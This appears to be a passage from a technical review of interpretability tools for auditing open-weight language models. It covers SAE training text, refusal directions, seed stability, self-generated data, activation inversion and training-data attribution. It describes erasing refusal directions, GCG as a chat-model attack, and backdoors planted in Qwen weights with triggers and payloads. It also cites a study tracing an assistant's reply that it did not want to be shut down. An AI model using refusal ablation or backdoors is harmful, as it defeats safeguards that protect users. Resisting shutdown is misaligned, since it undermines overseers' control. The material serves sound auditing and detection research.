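The passages that most strongly activated the latents support the same conclusion. In the chat SAE, the top two latents fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. In the web-text SAE, the top latent often fired at the end of the assistant's replies, and the second fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The experimenters also took the latent closest to the refusal direction in each SAE, erased its direction throughout the model, and tested the model on 100 harmful instructions. Erasing the chat latent prevented more refusals than erasing the web-text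 latent, and slightly more than erasing the refusal direction itself.

Their explanation is that the Pile contains plenty of text about bombs and terrorists but few requests for help making a bomb. Consistent with this, the closest latent in the autoencoder trained on web text seemed to represent harmful subject matter in general.

They then trained two more SAEs on the base version of Qwen's chat model, again using one dataset for each. The SAE trained on the base model with chats reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the one trained on the chat model with The Pile, so the choice of text mattered more for this task than the version of the model.

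The experimenters note that they studied only one small model and one older type of SAE, and that they trained a single SAE for each combination of model and dataset, without varying the random seed. They also note that the replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M come from many different chatbots, so Qwen's own replies might have worked better still.

### Why base-model SAEs often work on chat models

Other researchers have found that SAEs trained on base models work well on chat models, but this doesn't show that the choice of training text is unimportant. Lieberum and colleagues had the chat version of Gemma 2 9B write 1,024 replies, then used them to compare SAEs trained on the base model with SAEs trained on the chat model. The base-model SAEs increased the loss almost as little as the chat-model ones. Both sets were trained on the same pretraining documents, with chat markers added for the chat model,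 so the test shows that changing the model does little harm but doesn't measure what training on real conversations would have added.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, separated the effect of changing the text from that of changing the model. They trained SAEs on base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, using 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama. Switching from SlimPajama to chats increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, and then switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. The text again made more difference than the model, this time across three families and at three depths in each model.

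Galichin and colleagues also trained SAEs directly on chat models and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The borrowed SAEs did about 9% worse than these chat SAEs, which were trained on only a quarter as many tokens. Qwen2.5 was an exception, with hardly any loss from either change. They attribute this to the conversations in Qwen's pretraining data, which nobody outside Alibaba can check.

The study's name for what fine-tuning does is feature drift. On this account, the chat model mostly keeps the base model's directions but uses them in different contexts or at different strengths. To test it, Galichin and colleagues ran the same text through both versions of each model and kept the tokens where the two activations differed most, between 13% and 17% of the total. If x is the chat model's activation for such a token, x₀ the base model's and x̂ the SAE's reconstruction of x, they computed

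R = mean ‖x − x̂‖² / mean ‖x − x₀‖²

R was between 0.3 and 0.7. A value below 1 means that the base-model SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base model's own activation is. The latents active in the two versions overlapped by only 10% to 50%, so the SAE was describing the chat model's activations with a different selection of latents from the same dictionary.

This is good evidence that base-model directions can describe much of what is new in a chat model, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning adds no new directions, because a rare direction barely affects an average over many tokens. Lieberum and colleagues found that their base-model SAEs looked worse on unexplained variance than on loss. They suggested that fine-tuning mostly reweights old features but also adds some chat-specific ones, which have little effect on next-token prediction but might be the ones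 an auditor cares about.

Refusal is again a more demanding test. Galichin and colleagues tried to rebuild Gemma 2 2B's refusal direction from an SAE trained using only the base model and web text. The best single latent had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with the direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Eight latents together reached 0.30, and 64 reached 0.51, which accounts for about a quarter of the direction's squared length. Yet erasing the 64-latent version suppressed refusals about as well as erasing the true direction, and adding it made the model refuse roughly half of harmless requests.

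The two refusal experiments therefore agree more than their headline results suggest. In both, an SAE trained on web text spread refusal over dozens of latents. A researcher who already has the refusal direction can combine those latents to control refusal, but someone searching the dictionary for a single refusal latent would probably not find a good one.

With feature drift, a latent may fire in different contexts after fine-tuning, so a label based on the base model's activations may also be wrong for the chat model. Anyone who uses a base-model SAE should run chats through the chat model and recheck each label against the passages that activate the latent most strongly.

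### Chat markers and outsized activations

Chat models are trained on text in which special tokens mark where the user's turn and the reply begin. Text without these tokens is unfamiliar to the model, so both the Qwen refusal experiment and Google's Gemma 2 chat SAEs used them, even around ordinary documents.

Some tokens produce much larger activations than normal words, and squared error gives large activations a lot of influence. Google therefore left out the markers that open the user's turn, which are identical in every document. The Qwen team filtered out extremely large activations, which appeared most often on the first token of a sequence in two of its smaller models.

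Dropping every marker would be a mistake because the refusal latents in the Qwen experiment fired on the markers between the user's request and the reply. An SAE that never trained on those positions could easily have missed those latents.

### How many tokens and latents

Google trained each of its Gemma 2 SAEs on between 4 and 16 billion tokens, using the most for dictionaries of a million latents. Storing 8 billion activations from a single layer of Gemma 2 9B takes about 100 tebibytes, more than most outsiders have available.

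Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may not need hundreds of millions of training activations. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four types of SAE on 5, 25, 50 or 500 million activations from Gemma 2 2B, Pythia 160M and Qwen3 8B, using FineWeb text. SAEs trained on 25 or 50 million activations generally reconstructed activations almost as well as those trained on 500 million, and those trained on 5 million did only modestly worse. Single latents also detected named concepts about as well with less data. Scores for how well a language model could describe the latents went up in some settings and down in others.

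These savings apply to activations rather than to text. For the smaller budgets, Ghosh and colleagues kept 1%, 5% or 10% of the activations from each batch as they streamed FineWeb through the model, so the 5 million activations came from a much wider range of documents. A researcher with only 5 million tokens of text would have far less variety and might get worse results.

The study also compared two ways of choosing which activations to keep. Random sampling preserves the proportions of the original text. The other method repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen, which gives unusual activations more weight. This made the latents easier to describe in 79% of comparisons but worsened reconstruction, partly because it favoured large activations. This method may still suit someone looking for rare concepts, though the study did not score those separately.

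Training an SAE on more text of a single kind can make it worse at reconstructing other text. An outside developer released *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* in 2026, having trained each SAE only on coding text, first on 50 million tokens and then on 60 million more. On the model's written-out reasoning, the shortfall on the developer's reconstruction measure rose from 8.5% after the first stage to 16% after the second. The extra coding text had apparently made the dictionary less suited to ordinary reasoning.

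An SAE with a larger dictionary reconstructs better and has more room for rare concepts, but it may also use that room to split a concept it already has into narrower versions. Google generally recommends 64,000 or 256,000 latents, with 30 to 60 active on each token, in *gemma scope 2 4b it*, its model card for one set of chat SAEs. That's a sensible starting point for someone borrowing an SAE, but a researcher with a particular concept in mind should compare a few sizes.

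### Testing on the domain of interest

The easiest test is to measure how well the SAE reconstructs activations on text from the domain. Lieberum and colleagues did this for the different parts of The Pile. Their SAEs did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. They suspect this is because Gemma 1's pretraining data was mostly English. Someone auditing a Polish legal assistant would need only a few thousand Polish documents to test an English-heavy SAE before relying on it.

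Poor reconstruction is a good reason to reject an SAE, but the refusal results showed that good reconstruction is only a weak reason to trust one. The researcher should also check whether the SAE has usable latents for the concept in question, by finding latents with one set of labelled examples and scoring them on another set from a different source.

Heindrich and colleagues searched for answerability latents in Google's 131,000-latent SAEs for Gemma 2's chat version, and their results show why the second source matters. The latents they picked with SQuAD failed on BoolQ but did better on some other datasets. A few matched the linear probe on IDK, a dataset in the same style as SQuAD, and a few also did well on the celebrity questions that the probe had failed on.

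The SAEs had suitable latents for most of these datasets, but a latent's success on one dataset did not reliably predict its success on another. A researcher who tested only on SQuAD would therefore have chosen the wrong latents. In public SAEs for Llama 3, however, Heindrich and colleagues found no answerability latents. They never varied the SAEs' training text, so their results can't show whether more question-and-answer data would have produced a latent that works across datasets.

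### Separating the effect of text from the effect of chance

Two SAEs trained on the same text can learn mostly different latents if their random seeds differ, because the seed sets the random numbers from which training begins. So if a researcher trains one SAE on web text and another on chats, and most of their latents differ, the difference may come from the seed rather than the text.

Comparing two dictionaries takes some care because latents have no natural order. Latent 12 in one SAE may correspond to latent 9,041 in another. Each latent has two vectors: a decoder vector, which is its direction in the dictionary, and an encoder vector, which the SAE uses to calculate the latent's strength. For two vectors u and v, the cosine similarity is

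cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched latents with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best one-to-one pairing between two lists. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

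A similarity of 0.7 is very unlikely to be an accident. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity within about 0.016 of zero, and even the closest of 131,000 random directions to a given latent would almost never reach 0.1. But the threshold allows an angle of up to 46 degrees, so two latents that meet it can differ somewhat in meaning.

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on Pythia 160M with the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the seed. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. Overlap decreased with larger dictionaries and increased with longer training.

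Many of the unmatched latents looked meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it would fire. Its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and fired on fragments of words. A clear description is therefore not evidence that another run would find the same latent. Researchers have obtained plausible descriptions even from SAEs trained on models with random weights.

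The latents that matter most to reconstruction tend to reappear when an SAE is retrained with a different seed. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and calculated how often each latent reappeared under another seed. The average was about 75%, and most latents appeared in nearly every run or in almost none. GPT-2 is a small model and these dictionaries had only 16,384 latents, which probably explains some of the gap from Paulo and Belrose's lower figures. Removing unstable latents damaged reconstruction and prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents.

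The individual directions of the unstable latents changed with the seed, but together they covered much the same region of activation space each time, so they were not just noise. Different runs seem to divide that region differently. A concept can therefore be present in two SAEs without having a matching latent in both.

Unstable latents also fired less often than stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens against 0.44%, and more of them responded to surface details such as a fragment of a word. This matters for audits because the concept of interest is often rare, and a single SAE's latent for a rare concept may not appear in the next training run.

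One way to reduce disagreement between SAEs trained with different seeds is to train several and keep the latents that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues built a new SAE from the most stable latents in their pool and tuned it briefly, and it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Training on text generated by the model itself, as FaithfulSAE does, may also improve agreement between seeds.

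The amount of data affects how many latents match far more than it affects reconstruction. Ghosh and colleagues used Paulo and Belrose's rule to compare SAEs trained on less data with the version trained on 500 million activations. For one common type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of latents matched at 5 million activations, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For an older type, the figures were 28%, 41% and 47%.

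Even these results may be optimistic, because starting two SAEs from the same random numbers can make their dictionaries look more alike than their data would. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, the latent has the same index number in both SAEs. With thousands of latents, this would be very unlikely unless both runs shared a start. Google's original Gemma Scope has the same problem, because its developers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in it began from one seed. Gemma Scope 2 includes versions of some SAEs trained from different seeds, so people who reuse them can measure the variation without training anything.

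To measure the effect of changing the training text, a researcher needs at least two SAEs trained on the same text with different seeds. If those two share 42% of their latents, and a web-text SAE and a chat SAE with different seeds share 38%, the change of text accounts for only about 4 points of the 62-point mismatch. The other 58 points appear even when the text stays the same. Other scores need the same comparison. If one web-text SAE needs 32 latents to describe refusal, the researcher should check whether a second one needs 30 or 5.

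The Qwen refusal experiment had no such control. A fluke is somewhat less likely because three SAEs trained on chat data all reconstructed the refusal direction better than the web-text SAE did: the main one, one for the base model, and one trained on 100 million tokens of users' instructions alone. But all three comparisons used the same web-text SAE, so an unlucky seed for that SAE could have exaggerated all three differences. Galichin and colleagues' results on other models make it unlikely that the whole effect was luck, but the 32-to-1 figure comes from only one pair of SAEs.

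## Generating the missing text with the model itself

Training pushes a language model's predictions towards the proportions of its corpus. If 2% of the corpus were recipes, a model that had learned it perfectly would write a recipe about 2% of the time without a prompt. A model's own output can therefore stand in for training text that outsiders can't see. Anyone with suitable hardware can generate 100 million tokens from Qwen, for example.

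To sample a text, a program picks the first token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the input, and repeats. A text of n tokens comes out with probability

p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

which is the probability the model assigns to that text. The match with the corpus is only approximate. No model learns its corpus perfectly, and later training, such as tuning on conversations, moves the samples away from the pretraining data. Nor are the samples training documents, except where the model has memorised one and repeats it.

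### An SAE trained on the model's own text

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, tested whether this kind of text produces better SAEs. They suspected that public datasets contain text too unlike what the model has learned, and that an SAE trained on them wastes latents on peculiarities of the dataset.

They gave each model only the beginning-of-sequence token, which marks the start of a document, and let it generate text. Most models produced 100 to 120 million tokens. They then trained TopK SAEs on this text. These SAEs keep a fixed number of the strongest latents on each token (48 to 80 here) and set the rest to zero. For comparison, they also trained SAEs on The Pile, FineWeb, and three collections of instructions with answers. They trained each SAE with two random seeds.

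Their first measure, the shared feature ratio, compares two SAEs that differ only in seed. The Hungarian algorithm pairs up the latents by their decoder vectors, and

shared feature ratio = latents whose partner has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 / all latents

Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder vectors to match, so their percentages aren't comparable with these. The second measure, the fake feature ratio, uses sequences of random tokens:

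fake feature ratio = latents active on more than 10% of the random input / all latents

The shared feature ratios were as follows.

| Language model | Own samples | The Pile | FineWeb | Instruction data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.715 | – | – | 0.611 to 0.714 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.291 | – | – | 0.128 to 0.223 |
| GPT-2 | 0.526 | 0.541 | 0.521 | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.552 | 0.578 | 0.579 | – |
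| Gemma 2 2B | 0.388 | 0.389 | 0.423 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.184 | 0.222 | 0.225 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.091 | 0.107 | 0.094 | – |

SAEs trained on the model's own samples were clearly more stable than those trained on instruction data for Pythia 2.8B, but two of the three instruction datasets practically tied with the samples for Pythia 1.4B. Both web datasets gave more stable SAEs than the samples did on four of the five models. On GPT-2, one web dataset did better than the samples and the other did worse.

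Cho and colleagues also trained SAEs for Pythia 2.8B on samples from Pythia 1.4B, and the ratio fell to 0.229, about the same as with the better instruction datasets. They take this as evidence that a model's own text suits it best. But EleutherAI trained both models on the same corpus, so the smaller model's samples should be fairly familiar to the larger one. Each ratio comes from a single pair of seeds, so some of these gaps may be due to chance.

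The probing test measured how much useful information the SAE's reconstructed activations kept. A classifier used them to sort film reviews and Yelp reviews by sentiment, and sentences by whether they were grammatical. Across these three tasks and six models, the SAEs trained on each model's own samples beat both web-text SAEs in 12 of 18 comparisons. Eight of the 12 wins were by less than half a percentage point, and one was by 0.01 points. Their largest loss was bigger than any of their wins, with the FineWeb SAE 6.7 points better at film reviews on Gemma 2 2B. Average accuracy across all 18 comparisons was 81.0% with the model's own samples, 80.9% with FineWeb and 80.8% with The Pile.

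The samples also led to fewer fake features in five of seven models, but every ratio was below 0.6%. The drop from The Pile's ratio is about 20 latents out of 16,384 for Llama 3.1 8B and less than one latent for GPT-2. The researchers also didn't check whether these latents were meaningless. A latent that fires on a tenth of random tokens may also fire on a tenth of ordinary text, which makes it hard to interpret but doesn't show that it came from unsuitable data.

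The exceptions were the two Pythia models, which are the most informative cases because Pythia's real training corpus, The Pile, was one of the comparison sets. The samples and The Pile gave the same fake feature ratio on Pythia 1.4B, and The Pile did slightly better on Pythia 2.8B. We would expect this if a model's samples are a reasonable substitute for its corpus but no better than it. The study has no figures on whether The Pile also gives Pythia more stable SAEs, which would have been the most direct test.

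So there is little reason to generate 100 million tokens from a base model trained mostly on web pages when FineWeb is free to download. Generated samples look more useful when no public text resembles the training corpus. Cho and colleagues suggest using them for biology and robotics models, where data is expensive to produce. They didn't test instruction-tuned models, the kind auditors usually examine.

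### Starting tokens and temperature

One weakness of these samples is that they begin with a narrow range of tokens. Gemma 2 2B's samples used only 0.4% of its vocabulary as first tokens, or about 1,000 tokens out of 256,000. GPT-2 had the widest coverage, at 21%. Low coverage isn't necessarily a problem, since most tokens are unlikely to open a document, and over all positions the samples used at least 93% of each vocabulary. But the rest of a sample depends on how it opens, so samples that lack certain first tokens may lack whole kinds of documents. Cho and colleagues think this may be why web text gave more stable SAEs.

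They suggest two remedies but test neither. One is to choose the first token at random, with every token equally likely. With one sample per token, 256,000 samples would cover Gemma's whole vocabulary. But the samples would no longer follow the model's own proportions, and many would start with a fragment of a word.

The other is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less likely. At temperature T, a token with probability pᵢ gets the new probability

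pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Suppose one opening is 10,000 times as likely as another at a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature to 1.25 reduces that ratio to about 1,600, and raising it to 2 reduces it to 100. A program normally applies the same temperature to every token, so raising it to get rare openings also makes mistakes more likely in the middle of sentences, and the model then has to continue from them.

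*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) examined what several model families write from minimal prompts with no topic. The output covered a broad range of subjects, but each family had strong tendencies. GPT-OSS's output was 27.1% programming and 24.6% mathematics. Llama's most frequent subject was literature, at 9.1%, while Qwen often wrote multiple-choice questions. Many texts broke down into repeated phrases, so anyone training an SAE on such output should filter it first.

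GPT-OSS has no public base model, so an outsider can't tell how much of the programming in its output reflects the pretraining corpus and how much comes from later training. It would therefore be a mistake to treat percentages like these as estimates of the data mix its developers keep secret.

### Making a chat model write its own prompts

In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) got Llama 3's chat models to write both sides of a conversation by giving them only the special tokens that mark each turn. After the marker that opens the user's turn, the model wrote a plausible user request and ended the turn. The researchers then added the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model answered its own request.

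This method produced 4 million conversations for training other models, but it also suits an interpreter who needs chat-format text. The smaller Llama model generated 3 million conversations, or 1.28 billion tokens, in about 52 hours on four A100 graphics cards. Generating the requests took only an hour and a half of that time.

According to Xu and colleagues, the method works even when developers exclude users' turns from the training loss, so this training doesn't directly teach the model to write them. They suspect that the model still learns the distribution of requests. The requests it generates may therefore give a rough idea of the unpublished fine-tuning data, but nobody has shown how closely they match it.

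More than half of the larger model's requests were for information, followed by creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics. Fewer than 1% of conversations were potentially harmful, and most of those involved financial, medical or legal advice. Violent crime accounted for 0.001% of the smaller model's conversations, or about 30 in 3 million. Someone studying refusal would find very few examples here, and would do better to take harmful requests from a public dataset and have the model generate only the replies, much as Google did with public chat prompts for its Gemma 3 SAEs.

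There is a similar gap in mathematics between what a model writes unprompted and what it can do. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3's base model on 300,000 of the smaller model's conversations. The resulting model matched Meta's chat version on a benchmark of general requests, but it solved 52% of a set of school mathematics problems, while Meta's version solved 72%. They attributed the shortfall to the small share of reasoning problems in the generated data.

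They also tested temperatures from 1 to 1.2. Higher settings made the requests much more varied and somewhat harder, but slightly lowered their quality. They steered the subject by putting a description of the assistant before the user's turn. A description of a mathematics tutor produces mathematics questions, and a description written in Chinese produces questions in Chinese. An auditor of a Polish legal assistant could describe that assistant in Polish to get legal questions in Polish.

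Even at temperature 1, chat models produce less varied text than base models. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) sampled 50 completions for each of eight prompts that left the topic open. The chat model's topics were much more concentrated than the base model's in every domain. If the developer has also released a base model, it makes sense to sample from both.

### How many samples a rare behaviour needs

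Suppose a behaviour appears in a fraction p of samples. The probability that n independent samples all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If a behaviour appears once in a million samples, a researcher who generates 100,000 samples will miss it about 90% of the time (np = 0.1, and e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90). A collection of 100 million tokens, the size Cho and colleagues used, holds about 195,000 samples of 512 tokens each and would contain no example of the behaviour 82% of the time.

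If a model shows a behaviour in one of every million samples, a researcher needs about 3 million samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. By the same formula, finding no sign of a behaviour in 100,000 samples rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about one in 33,000. Each sample must be drawn separately from the start, so a thousand continuations of the same opening don't count as a thousand samples.

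Three million samples is affordable, as Magpie's running time shows, but somebody or something then has to recognise the one that matters.

Changing the prompt can help far more than drawing more samples. If one text in a million mentions a particular drug, a prompt that names the drug will make nearly every sample mention it, but an auditor would only write that prompt if they already suspected the drug. Unprompted samples won't reveal a backdoor with a secret trigger unless the model happens to write the trigger.

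### Generating text for a chosen direction

Sometimes a researcher has a direction in activation space, from a probe, an SAE or the weights, and wants to know what text activates it most strongly. Searching a corpus can find only passages that the corpus contains.

Earlier attempts to write such text from scratch used optimised prompts. Zou and colleagues published greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) in 2023 as a way to attack chat models. It starts from a string of tokens, uses gradients to find substitutions likely to raise a score, tries several hundred of them, keeps the best, and repeats. Because the score doesn't measure readability, the results are usually gibberish. Evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), from 2024, adds a penalty for improbable strings.

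De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, trained a language model to write the text directly. The model under study, which they call the subject, was Qwen3.6-27B, and their generator began as a copy of it. They insert the direction v into the generator's residual stream at a placeholder token, and the generator writes a text x. The unmodified subject then reads x, and the score is the closest match between v and its activation hₜ at any token t:

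s(v, x) = maxₜ cos(v, hₜ(x))

The generator first learned from 8 million pairs of directions and texts. Half were activations paired with the web text that had produced them, and half were SAE directions paired with the passages that activated them most strongly. The second stage was reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely, with the subject's score as the main reward. This method needs no labels, unlike activation oracles, which answer questions about an activation in words and usually learn from labelled questions and answers. It still depends on public English web text, which supplied the examples and many of the directions.

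De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested the generator on 486 activations from held-out web pages. They ran GCG and EPO on only 64 of these because of the compute required. The scores below come from activations with the average activation subtracted.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Generator, one text | 0.76 |
| Generator, best of 8 | 0.82 |
| Generator, best of 64 | 0.85 |
| Search of 10 million tokens of web text | 0.57 |
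| EPO | 0.40 |
| GCG | 0.39 |

GCG took 82 times as much computing time per direction as producing 64 texts with the generator, and EPO took 280 times as much. GCG's strings were about as improbable as random tokens.

Ten million tokens is a small corpus, however, and each doubling of its size raised the search score by about 0.025. If that trend continued, searching roughly 1.7 billion tokens would match a single generated text. The researchers don't make this extrapolation, and a search that large would take much more compute, but public datasets are easily big enough. The generator's lead also shrank outside English web text. When the search used a corpus from the right domain, the generator scored higher in 12 of 21 other languages, programming languages and mathematical sources, and lower in seven, including Hindi, Thai and SQL.

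### Checking that the text is not degenerate

A generator rewarded only on activations could learn to write nonsense that scores well. De Schamphelaere and colleagues checked for this using 400 activations and the passages they came from. They measured each text's probability under Gemma 4 31B, a model from a different family, and found that the generated texts were slightly more probable than the original passages. They also had Claude Sonnet 5 judge which text in each pair was more coherent. It chose the original in about a third of the pairs and the generated text in about a sixth, and rated the rest as ties.

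This is good evidence that the generator writes normal prose for normal activations. The check didn't cover SAE latents or backdoor directions, which may not match any real passage. The researchers also acknowledge that nobody has tested how far such training can go before the text degrades.

On 512 SAE latents, a batch of eight generated texts activated the intended latent 89% of the time, but only 62% of the time for the rarest quarter of latents. The failed texts were mostly coherent passages about something related, but running them through the subject model reveals the failure because the latent stays off. A language model given 16 real passages for each latent, but not its direction, succeeded on 84% of the same rare latents. Text that activates them therefore exists, but the generator often couldn't produce it from the direction alone. It had the most trouble with latents that represent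 a position in a template, list or table.

The generated texts are also too alike to give good labels. For one latent, nearly all of them described an analysis that had identified dozens of known compounds, so the label was about chemical analyses. The corpus passages showed that the latent responds to scientific findings in general. Across all latents, labels based on generated text matched 38% of new passages that activated the latent, compared with 71% for labels based on corpus passages.

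### Reading planted backdoors

The test closest to an audit used 48 backdoors that the researchers planted in Qwen3.6-27B. Each was a small addition to one weight matrix, built from a "read" vector that responds to the trigger and a "write" vector that produces the payload, the words the model then outputs. One backdoor made the model produce "rage, hate, destroy" after the word "Norway".

For the 32 backdoors with ordinary words as triggers, 85% of the texts generated from the write vector contained a payload word, compared with 2% of passages from a corpus search. Of the texts generated from the read vector, 69% contained the trigger, compared with 49% for the search. These are upper bounds, because each vector can have either sign and the researchers kept whichever worked better. For the 16 backdoors with a three-digit code as the trigger, none of the generated texts contained the code.

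The researchers already had the vectors, but an auditor would first have to extract them from the weights. An auditor would also have trouble telling which texts to trust. Anyone can check a text by running it through the subject, which is one of the method's main attractions, but this check failed for the write vectors. The generator's best texts scored 0.066 on average, about the same as the 0.065 that a corpus search reaches for a random direction. The corpus search for the real write vectors reached 0.088, so an auditor who ranked texts by score would have preferred the corpus passages, which almost never named the payload.

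## Recovering training data and tracing behaviour to it

If an open-weight model recommends a dangerous dose of a common drug, an auditor will want to know which training documents the dose came from, because they would respond differently to a widely copied web page than to a false claim planted in the fine-tuning data. Researchers who need activations can run the model on public text or its own samples instead of the training corpus, but neither can show where a behaviour came from.

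### Estimating the effect of one document

The surest way to learn what a document contributed to a model is to retrain the model without it and compare the two versions. This takes a full training run per document, so nobody does it for a large model. Influence functions, which statisticians devised in the 1970s, estimate the result without retraining. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) scaled them to language models with up to 52 billion weights.

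The influence of a document z on a quantity f is

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, and f is the quantity the auditor wants to explain, such as the log-probability of the dangerous dose. L(z, θ) is the model's loss on the document z, which measures how badly the model predicts the text. The gradient ∇L(z, θ) has one number per weight, showing how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. Moving the weights a small step in the direction −∇L(z, θ) would make the model predict the document better.

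H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss on the training data curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the document's effect in directions where the rest of the data tightly constrains the weights, and enlarges it where the constraint is weak. ∇f(θ) measures how f changes with each weight, so the whole product is a single number. Dividing it by the number of training documents estimates the change in f from adding one more copy of z.

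The calculation needs the text of z, so an auditor can use it to score and rank documents they already have, but not to find others. H also comes from the training data, and an outsider would have to estimate it from substitute text. An outsider could still score ten million public web pages this way. But a high score would only mean that training on that page should make the dangerous answer more likely, which can also be true of a page the developer never used.

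Grosse and colleagues had a pretraining corpus but could search only a fraction of it. In one test, they looked for the sequences that most influenced an assistant's reply that it didn't want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the top sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. For a model with 52 billion weights, the top sequences included a scene in which a spaceship's computer is reluctant to part from its crew, and another about a man close to death in a desert. The influence on a typical output was spread across many sequences, so even a perfect search might not find a single sequence or a few that explain it.

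### Whether the top-ranked documents are the right ones

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with large models. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, therefore tested whether influence functions find the right text. They trained pairs of small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, giving one model the whole corpus and the other the same corpus without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. If only the first model learned the pattern or fact, the removed sentences had probably taught it, so a good method should rank them among the most influential.

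Results varied widely. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the pattern. For reflexives such as "himself", the best figure was 30% in the model trained on the most text and higher in models trained on less. BM25, an ordinary keyword-search formula, scored 100%. For facts, the best influence method reached 35% on one corpus and 26% on Wikipedia.

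Some of the other top-ranked sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". But for facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences from one of the better methods mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, while 19% mentioned both.

The deletions also showed that a fact may have no identifiable source. The Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the facts that its corpus supported well. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of a fact, and many that mentioned only one, then retrained the model. It lost only 261 of these facts. The filter probably missed some wordings, and the model may have guessed some answers from related facts, in which case no particular document was the source of those answers.

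The evidence on fine-tuning is also discouraging. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings tested, partly because a change in the weights doesn't reliably produce a matching change in behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several other studies in which the estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the data. Influence scores are a reasonable way to choose documents for a person to read, but they are weak evidence that a document caused an answer.

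### Searching the corpus of a fully open model

If a model is fully open, an auditor can search its training data for the words in its output instead of relying on an estimate. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this for the OLMo models. For the 32-billion-weight OLMo 2, the tool covers 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, from pretraining to the final tuning.

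The tool finds the longest stretches of a reply that appear word for word in the training data. It keeps the ones made of the least common tokens, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and uses BM25 to rank the documents by how well they match the conversation. For speed, Liu and colleagues indexed every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, so looking up a phrase is much like finding a word in a dictionary. Repeatedly halving a list of 4.6 trillion entries narrows it to one in about 42 steps. The tool handles an average reply of 458 tokens in about 4.5 seconds.

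In one example, OLMo solved a competition problem that required the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10. The line of working that calculates this number as 210 appears word for word in the fine-tuning data. This helps in judging how much of the solution the model worked out for itself. However, Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of an output, since the model might have written the same words without training on that document.

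A failed search is also weak evidence, because the tool misses paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. It did well on snippets of 7 tokens. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it fell far behind a method designed for such changes, because each new name broke the match into short fragments that appear in many programs.

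### Estimating the data mix from the tokenizer

Most open-weight models are released without their training corpus, but all include a tokenizer, which the developer usually built from text. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes and merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units into a new token. It then recounts the pairs and merges again, tens of thousands of times. The tokenizer file lists the merges in order, so each entry shows which pair was the most frequent at that point.

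Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, used this order to estimate what share of the text was in each language or of each type. A made-up example with two kinds of text shows how. Suppose one pair of characters appears 300 times per million bytes in English and 100 times in code, while another appears 100 times in English and 400 times in code. Let α be the share of code. If the tokenizer merged the first pair while both were available, then

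300(1 − α) + 100α ≥ 100(1 − α) + 400α

which means that α is at most 0.4. A merge that went the other way would give a lower limit. Thousands of merges narrow the range to almost a single value.

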